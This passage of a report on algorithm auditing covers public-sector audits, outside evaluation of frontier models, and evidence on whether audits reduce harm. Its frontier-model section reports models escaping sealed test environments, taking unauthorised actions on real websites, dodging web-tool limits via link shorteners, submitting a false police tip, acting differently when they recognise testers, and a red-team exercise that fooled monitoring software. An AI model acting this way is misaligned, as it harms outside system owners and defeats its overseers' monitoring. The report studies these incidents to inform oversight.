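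Auditors can also publish their expectations before they begin, which makes it harder for an agency to complain that they invented the standard afterwards. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which examines the national government, first published a framework of conditions that algorithms should meet. It then checked nine government algorithms against that framework in *Algoritmes getoetst*.

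Most of these auditors can only make recommendations, and an agency can accept every one and then take years to act, or do the easy parts first. Rotterdam accepted all six recommendations in 2021 and still had an incomplete register at the next audit. New York's buildings department disagreed that the problem was its responsibility. In both cases, the auditor could only follow up with another report.

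Public auditors also tend to examine management more than outcomes. Rotterdam's Court of Audit and New York's Comptroller both asked who was responsible, what records existed and whether anyone had tested for bias. These questions suit their staff and can cover many algorithms at once, but the answers don't show how many people a system wrongly selected, which is the most important number. Journalists calculated that number for Rotterdam two years after the audit. A court of audit, with its legal access and one or two data scientists, could have calculated it while the decision about the model was still open.

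Agencies acted quickly when someone with authority over the system already wanted an answer or feared the consequences of ignoring one. Amsterdam's official had promised a fair model and faced a council that would hold him to it. Rotterdam's report came out during a national scandal. New York's new office would depend less on such circumstances if it used its power to take corrective action. But its staff will work for the city government whose tools they assess, and a mayor has already abolished a similar post.

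## Frontier models: testing before release and outside review afterwards

Outside evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, usually see only what the developer agrees to show them, whereas New York's comptroller could demand city agencies' records. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let evaluators study its internal records for eleven weeks, then stopped them from publishing most of the evidence they had found most useful.

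### What is different about a general-purpose model

The supermarket's auditor began by writing down what the hiring tool was for and whom it would score. An auditor can't do that for a model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions. CDT points out that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse such systems, and that people disagree about the main risks. Evaluators therefore concentrate on what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network, and on how it behaves when a task goes wrong. These tests identify possible harms but don't measure how much harm has occurred.

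The public release date also doesn't cleanly separate testing from use, because a developer's staff work with new models before customers get them. If staff already rely on a model for real decisions, an audit completed before its public release can still be too late to count as a pre-deployment audit.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed the risks from AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies let METR test internal models and read their step-by-step reasoning, according to METR's announcement, reposted by Backlist as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control.

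A model may also behave differently when it recognises a tester. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be working for. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, so the change in behaviour is harder to spot. A model may treat testers differently without anyone at the company intending it, unlike Meta, which had to track Japanese regulators' searches to show them a cleaner library of advertisements.

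Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that reviewing random conversations does not help anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors have reason to review ordinary use, which shows how the model normally behaves, and to run deliberate tests, which can expose dangers that have not yet arisen.

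### Who tests a model before release

Developers test their own models and publish some of the results. Anthropic issues a "system card" with each new model and a longer risk report every three to six months, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

Some outside evaluators get early access to models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models' hacking skills, and METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. For hacking tests, Anthropic gives evaluators versions with weaker safeguards than customers get, so they can measure what the model can do.

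METR does not fit neatly into the four kinds of auditor described earlier. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and they have given it access and free use of their models. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven-week study, so it did not risk losing a fee. But a company that dislikes METR's findings can deny it access next time, which gives METR some of the same reasons for caution as a contracted auditor.

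Outsiders can also test a safeguard. In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to succeed. That conclusion holds only while models write their plans where a monitor can read them.

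A third kind of review examines the developer's argument that a model is safe. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found the evidence inadequate. Some of the evidence came from a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. The review improved Anthropic's argument, and METR expected the company to revise the public report, but the findings gave Anthropic no reason to change the model.

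### When outside testing changed something

The best-documented changes followed several incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluation firm had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly left the test environment connected.

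On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes that followed. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a filter that blocks escape attempts before they run and alerts a person. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to follow new rules, such as checking before each test that the environment is sealed.

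The institute's finding probably contributed to these changes, but Anthropic was responding to both sets of incidents, and it had discovered the first set itself after a competitor's disclosure. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were also slowing or limiting some releases. So much happened that summer that it would be hard to attribute those decisions to any one test.

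In August, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for METR when they found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch that the first search had missed. METR did not find the incident itself, but Anthropic might have taken longer to find it without METR's review. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious. A weakness of this search is that Claude may overlook the same kinds of misconduct that it commits.

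None of these cases shows an outside tester stopping a release. They do show that a test can cause harm, because these hacking tests reached computer systems whose owners had no part in the testing. By contrast, an auditor who examines a hiring tool's old records cannot accidentally reject a real applicant.

### Claude's actions on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic published the results of an internal review of how Claude had behaved in evaluations and in the company's own use. Anthropic describes four kinds of unintended action:

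- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. The company considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the hacking incidents. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

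In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes one way for a test to harm outsiders, but the company will learn less about how Claude behaves on real websites, where customers use it.

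Only Anthropic had the records needed for most of this review, and it also decided which cases to describe and how serious they were. Its August risk report had revealed another problem, a gap in its screening for misuse that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring because Anthropic had volunteered so many problems, but only if the company had not silently left out the worst of them.

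### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from other causes such as more computing power.

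In its public August risk report, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. In a private version, its central estimate was just below 2, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

METR examined the question between 12 August and 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself.

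METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the method. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and from Brinsa.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with before |
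|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark score, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score, with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same score, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Staff polls about their own productivity | 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence |

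The drop to 1.4 may have occurred because earlier figures understated how good Anthropic's models were, or because the models are less tuned to benchmarks than their competitors. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

These figures can't establish whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of exactly 2. The main analysis's confidence interval extends well below and well above 2, and not everyone on the METR team agreed with the conclusion. A threshold like this works better if precautions start when the estimate gets close to it, rather than only after the company proves it has crossed it.

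### What Anthropic redacted and what it did next

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up.

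That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what makes AI research faster could help competitors speed up their own and worsen the problem METR was studying. But readers cannot check whether each redaction served that purpose. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR said they left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A government institute could read the full version and check whether the conclusions follow from it, much as the back-checks in Gujarat tested auditors' readings.

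METR had worked on different terms a few weeks earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review but redacted nothing.

| | Access | Anthropic's control over publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
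| October review by Jurkovic and colleagues | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact | None |
| November assessment by METR | Non-public data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The evaluators with more access saw more information that the company wanted to keep secret. A lack of redactions may therefore mean only that the evaluators saw little sensitive information.

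METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published both documents on 5 November. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told potential investors in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argued that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that METR influenced the change, but Anthropic said it based the change on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

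On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, so even if METR's work contributed to the delay, the effect on safety may be small.

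### What the law requires

Nearly all this outside review was voluntary, but state laws are beginning to change that, as the table shows. The table draws mainly on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No yearly audit |
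| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No yearly audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Publish a safety framework and update it yearly, report on new models before release | Every year from 2028 |

New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Companies that large may care less about the fine than about the publicity from a violation.

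Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check it. They defend this approach as a way to learn about risks before lawmakers commit to stricter rules, but accept that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models.

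Illinois's law goes further by setting rules for the auditor's access, for keeping records and for publishing results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors.

A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and had not previously backed a federal audit requirement. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Amodei's November essay also proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power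 to block risky training.

### Keeping a promise and being safe

A law that requires a yearly audit may not require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. The Transparency Coalition describes the auditor's job as verifying that a company follows state law and its own safety protocols, which is a compliance audit.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test every new model's ability to plan a cyberattack, and not to release any model that succeeds in more than 20 per cent of trials.

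| | Compliance audit | Safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Is the model safe enough to release? |
| Evidence | Test records, dates and approvals | New tests, incidents and attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| Who sets the standard | Mostly the developer, within the law | No agreed standard yet |
| What a favourable result can miss | A limit of 20 per cent that is too high, or a test that is too easy | A broken promise that did no harm this time |

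In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold without saying so. Reporting both conclusions told readers about a possible failure in the company's warning system and made them less likely to be alarmed about models that METR considered low-risk.

Compliance audits are easier to carry out and harder to dispute, and they make it riskier for a company to publish a promise and then ignore it. But they also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to "consider" test results can hardly fail an audit. The DNA software standard that told laboratories to "address" accuracy had the same problem. Singer and colleagues say California still has to decide how much detail frameworks must contain. If the state accepts vague frameworks, auditors will have little to check.

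### Capture and speed

Supporters of mandatory AI audits compare them to financial audits. The Transparency Coalition points out that an accounting firm stakes its reputation when it approves a company's books, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. The Gujarat experiment gives reason to doubt that reputation alone will keep auditors honest when the company they audit chooses and pays them.

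David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by making them too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. This is a real risk when large companies help write the rules. New York's revenue threshold exempts most small developers, so the objection is weaker for laws like that one. It applies more to a power to block training, since the government might rely on the leading companies' advice about which training is risky.

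Auditors may also become too friendly with the people they audit. In September Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo agreed, and pictured auditors going for drinks with the staff on Friday nights. But Chiodo also argued that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Short placements, with different evaluators each time, would give auditors some of that access but less time to make friends.

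The shortage of experts adds to the problem. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and many people with those skills work for developers or may want to. One person who helped write *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one who advised on it has joined OpenAI.

Auditors may also struggle to keep pace. Some of Anthropic's best tests of research ability no longer distinguish between its models because the scores are too close to the maximum, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic's models now improve as much in one year as they used to in two. Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, and each could cover as much change as two years used to bring, or more if progress keeps accelerating. The law requires developers to produce a report before deploying a new or modified frontier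 model, so a natural next step would be for an auditor to check that report before the release, in addition to the yearly audit.

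## What studies show about whether audits change outcomes

Laws such as Illinois's are based on the assumption that audited systems do less harm than unaudited ones, but few studies have tested this. Most studies of audits describe what the auditor found, and some describe how the company responded, but very few count how many people were better off afterwards.

### What would count as proof

To test convincingly whether an audit changes outcomes, researchers need to measure something that matters to people, such as job interviews, loans or injuries, and measure it again after there has been time for repairs. They also need to compare the audited systems with similar ones that nobody audited, and to separate the audit's effect from the effects of bad publicity, a lawsuit or an upgrade the company had already planned.

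HireVue stopped using facial analysis after ORCAA's audit, but Birhane and colleagues note that it announced changes only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. With one company and no comparison group, nobody can tell how much the audit contributed.

An audit can also look effective merely because of when it was ordered. Suppose the supermarket orders an audit after a month in which its hiring tool rejected unusually many women. The next month will probably be closer to normal even if the auditor does nothing, but a simple before-and-after comparison would count that change as an effect of the audit.

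The table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation accepts a recommendation | Rotterdam accepted all six from its court of audit | Whether it acts on them |
| Procedures change | Upstart tests its lending model before every update | Whether the tests lead to a fairer model |
| The product changes | Face analysis companies reduced their error rates | Whether anyone was treated better |
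| Decisions about people change | A court stops benefit cuts that an algorithm had calculated | Whether the audit caused the change |
| Harm falls further than in a comparison group | Pollution fell at plants in Gujarat's new audit system | Whether the same would happen elsewhere |

Most of the evidence from hiring, credit and city government concerns promises, procedures and products.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

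*Gender Shades* is the best-studied AI audit because one of its authors later repeated the test. The original audit, in May 2017, measured how often products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misjudged the gender of people in photographs. The auditors sent the results to each company in December 2017 without naming the other two, then published all three names in February 2018.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three products on the same photographs in August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

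| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ (named) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM (named) | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

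All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. Errors for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. This is good evidence that the audit influenced the products.

The study is weaker evidence of how large the first audit's influence was. Amazon and Kairos have no 2017 results, so nobody can compare their rate of improvement with that of the companies named in the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose these two companies at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. If Kairos improved its product because of that audit, the comparison understates the audit's effect.

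The larger improvement for darker-skinned women does not establish that the audit caused it. Errors for lighter-skinned men were already close to zero, so almost any general upgrade would have helped darker-skinned women more. IBM released its new version only 66 days after it received the results, so it may already have been working on an upgrade.

*Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon also released an updated version of its product after an audit named the company. In later tests, Amazon's and Microsoft's products had smaller gaps on gender classification, which public audits of both companies had covered, than on other tasks. This rough evidence suggests that naming a company seems to get the publicised fault reduced, but perhaps not others.

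Companies can also choose a more flattering measure. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, while the follow-up found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only answers to which its product gave a confidence score of at least 99 per cent.

None of these figures measures harm to people. Police use face recognition mainly to match a face to an identity, and a product can improve at judging gender without improving at matching. No one recorded how customers used the products before and after the updates. Fixing the products could also cause harm. To make its data more diverse, IBM built a face recognition dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to be in it.

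In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped or paused selling the technology to police. These decisions may have protected more people than the accuracy improvements did. Campaigners and legislators had cited *Gender Shades* for two years by then, but the decisions also followed nationwide protests over racial justice. Nobody can say whether the companies would have acted without the protests.

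When a product's output is itself the harm, changing the product comes closer to reducing harm. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes how outside researchers and Twitter's own staff found that the company's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces. Twitter stopped using the tool for most image previews and showed whole photographs instead, which largely removed this harm, although the case has no comparison group.

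### The health-care algorithm: a simulation and a prototype

In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, an audit of an algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

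The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, including the algorithm's scores and later test results. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

The fault arose because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs, and the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so an auditor who checked only their accuracy would have found little wrong.

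Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to estimate how many patients this affected. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Many accounts quote this increase, but it was simulated and doesn't show that anyone's care changed.

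Other figures in the study give a better idea of what a repair might achieve.

| Group of patients | Black share | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified automatically under the original algorithm | 17.7% | Real scores |
| Qualified automatically after the swap | 46.5% | Simulation |
| Highest-risk 3% in a new model that predicts costs | 14.1% | Test on held-out records |
| Highest-risk 3% in a new model that predicts chronic conditions | 26.7% | Test on held-out records |
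| Actually enrolled in the programme | 19.2% | Real decisions, before any repair |
| Enrolled if the same number of places went to those with the worst predicted health | 29.2% | Simulation |

The last two rows are the most relevant to patients because they compare real enrolment with a simulation that fills the same number of places. If those places had gone only to the patients with the worst predicted health, Black patients' share of them would have been ten percentage points higher. That is a substantial change, but much smaller than the 29 points in the headline result. The simulation leaves out doctors' judgement and administrative obstacles to enrolment, so a real fix might have a larger or smaller effect.

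In response to the audit, the developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. At equal scores, Black patients in the developer's data had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients under the original algorithm and 7,758 more under the new version, which reduced the gap by 84 per cent. Obermeyer later said he and his colleagues had found similar results with other partners, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*.

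Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that sold the algorithm, was more defensive publicly. It called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use more than cost to select patients, according to Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. New York regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the algorithm or show that there was no problem with it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* describes an initiative, founded a month after the study appeared, that helps health systems list their algorithms and check them for similar faults.

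These responses confirm that the fault was real and that developers could reduce it, but they don't establish how many more Black patients received help. When the study appeared, using the improved version in practice was still a goal. Even a fair score may not lead to fair enrolment. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* points out that enrolment also depends on whether staff can reach patients, whether patients trust them and whether they share a language. A health system could settle the question by comparing enrolment at hospitals that had switched to a corrected version with enrolment at those that had not yet switched.

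### Meta's housing adverts: a target for outcomes

In June 2022, Meta reached a settlement with the US Justice Department that required it to meet a numerical target for reducing bias. Journalists had tested Facebook's advertising for years, and Birhane and colleagues list the settlement among the results of that testing. Under the agreement, Meta dropped a tool that let housing advertisers find people similar to their existing customers. It also agreed to build a system that would make the people who saw a housing advert more like the people who were eligible to see it.

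In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets, which Meta had to reach by the end of that year. Meta had to keep the difference between the audience eligible to see an advert and the audience that saw it to at most 10 per cent, for 91.7 per cent of housing adverts by sex and 81 per cent by estimated race or ethnicity. For example, if women make up 50 per cent of the people eligible to see an advert for a flat and 58 per cent of those who see it, the difference is 8 points, which is within the limit.

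Guidehouse, an outside consulting firm, reviewed Meta's compliance with the agreement, which a court could enforce until June 2026. Meta therefore had much less freedom than employers have under New York City's hiring law.

The targets come closer to measuring harm than an error rate does, because seeing a housing advert is a real opportunity, but they do not show whether more Black families found homes. They are also measured against the audience the advertiser chose, so if an advertiser selects an area where few Black people live, Meta can meet the target while showing the advert to hardly any Black people. Meta accepted the terms to settle a federal discrimination case, so the results offer little evidence about the effect of audits alone.

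### Random workplace inspections in California

Safety inspections offer stronger evidence, because California's workplace safety regulator chose some of the workplaces it inspected at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of those workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the regulator did not choose. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or put companies out of business.

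Random selection matters because regulators often inspect after an accident, when injuries are likely to fall anyway. The study also measured injuries by compensation claims, which inspectors did not control because injured workers file them whether or not an inspector has visited.

The result shows that an outside check can reduce harm, but AI audits lack several conditions that probably helped. California's inspectors could order repairs and impose fines, whereas most AI auditors can only recommend changes. A missing machine guard is easy to recognise, and the employer usually knows how to fix it. Workers also know when they have been injured, while a rejected applicant may never learn that a tool made a mistake.

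The study measured the effect of an actual inspection, not of the whole inspection system. Every employer in the comparison group knew an inspector might come, and some may have improved safety for that reason. In Gujarat, by contrast, doubling the number of government inspections had no clear effect on pollution, so more inspections may do little if they rarely lead to a penalty.

### How often audits lead to accountability

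Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, campaign groups, government, law firms and consultancies. They call concrete results such as product recalls, redesigns and bans "fairly uncommon". Their evidence does not support a more exact figure, because the effects of most academic audits were unclear and often emerged only years after publication.

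Part of the explanation may be that academics who audited a product, model or algorithm seldom demanded specific changes. Only 14 per cent of the abstracts of their studies contained the word "accountability".

According to the review, journalists had the most effect, and campaign groups also did well, often through the courts. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to benefits for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, the legal group Foxglove helped overturn an algorithm that had graded school-leaving exams and halt another that sorted visa applications. In these cases, a court or government changed the decisions themselves, so outcomes changed for the people affected. But each case also involved a legal challenge, so it is difficult to credit the audit alone.

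The ranking of auditors may overstate the effect of journalism and understate that of contracted audits. For journalism, Birhane and colleagues examined ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets, which are prominent partly because their investigations had effects. Including less successful investigations by smaller newspapers would lower the average. After a contracted audit, a company may repair a fault under a confidentiality agreement, and reviewers would not know about it.

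The researchers also concluded that the timing of an audit and the type of auditor matter less than its goal, target, design and communication. An auditor who names a company and asks for a specific fix is harder to ignore than one who describes a general problem. *Can AI be Auditable?*, however, says auditing before deployment is "far more effective". Its examples, Twitter and face analysis, do not support this claim because both involve systems already in use. Neither work compares similar systems audited at different times, so it remains unclear whether earlier audits are more effective.

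### The charge that audits protect harmful systems

Some critics argue that audits make matters worse. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, published in ICLR Blogposts, makes this argument. In its account, a company hires a friendly auditor, who picks a fairness measure the system is likely to pass and tests the system outside the setting where people use it. The company then cites the favourable report in court, in its advertising and to its staff, and regulators and campaigners turn their attention elsewhere.

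Two cases fit parts of this account. HireVue presented a narrow review as a broad endorsement, and a US court treated compliance with a weak standard as a reason to admit DNA evidence. These cases show that a company and a court relied on weak audits, but showing that the audits prolonged harm would require evidence that someone would have restricted the systems sooner without the audits.

The essay also treats failing to stop a system and making it look respectable as the same charge. One of its main examples is the score for predicting reoffending that ProPublica audited in 2016. Courts continued to use the score, but the audit hardly made it look respectable. The essay wrongly blames developers for removing race from the health-care algorithm instead of changing what it predicted. Obermeyer and colleagues state that race was never an input, and the trial version did change the prediction.

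Defenders of auditing reply that weak design is to blame. The best evidence for this is the Gujarat experiment, in which better incentives for auditors helped more than they would have if auditing itself were the problem.

Critics can answer that audits are weakly designed because the organisations that face them often help to write the rules. In New York, for example, industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered hiring tool. A better design protects no one if legislatures will not adopt it. Gujarat is only a partial counterexample, because the regulator there adopted random assignment only after an unusual experiment that it had helped to run.

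The essay is closer to the defenders of audits than its title suggests. It calls audits incomplete, not useless, and makes three proposals that an audit could include: affected people should help set the standards, they should be able to challenge decisions, and developers should need written justification to deploy a system whose false positive rate for one group is more than 20 per cent above the others'.

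Researchers could test the claim that audits give false reassurance by showing 600 purchasing managers the same description of a flawed hiring tool. One third would see no audit, one third a shallow, favourable audit, and one third a thorough audit that reports the flaw. If the shallow audit made managers more willing to buy the tool than no audit did, it would be harmful. The responses to the thorough audit would show whether managers act on bad news.

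### A plan for measuring whether audits work

A regulator could run a much better test than any in the AI field so far by choosing at random which companies to audit first. For example, if it had a list of 400 employers that use hiring tools and enough auditors for half of them this year, it could audit 200 chosen at random now and the other 200 after 18 months. Until the second group is audited, the regulator could compare the two groups' outcomes to estimate the effect of the audits.

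1. Before the draw, the regulator publishes the main outcome, the date of measurement and the method of analysis. The main outcome might be the gap in interview rates between matched applications with and without parental leave.
2. A separate team sends matched applications to all 400 employers before the first audits and again a year later. The team does not know which employers the auditors have visited.
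3. The auditors examine the first 200 employers and record whether they found a fault, who learned of it and what changed.
4. The regulator compares all the employers in the two groups, including any that refused the audit. Leaving out the refusals would make the audits look better if the worst employers were the most likely to refuse.
5. It publishes the result even if the audits made no difference.

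The records from step 3 would help explain a disappointing result. If auditors found faults at 80 employers and only 10 fixed them, the regulator would need stronger powers more than better auditors.

The trial has to be large. With *k* employers in each group and *m* pairs of applications sent to each employer, the smallest effect that the follow-up measurement has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly

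2.8 × √[2(*σ*² + *D*/*m*) / *k*],

where *D* is the share of pairs in which only one applicant gets an interview, and *σ* is the typical variation in the true gap from one employer to another. The table assumes that *D* is 15 per cent and *σ* is 5 percentage points.

| Employers in each group | Pairs per employer | Total pairs | Smallest effect detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 4.0 points |
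| 100 | 60 | 12,000 | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 20 | 8,000 | 2.8 points |
| 400 | 20 | 16,000 | 2.0 points |

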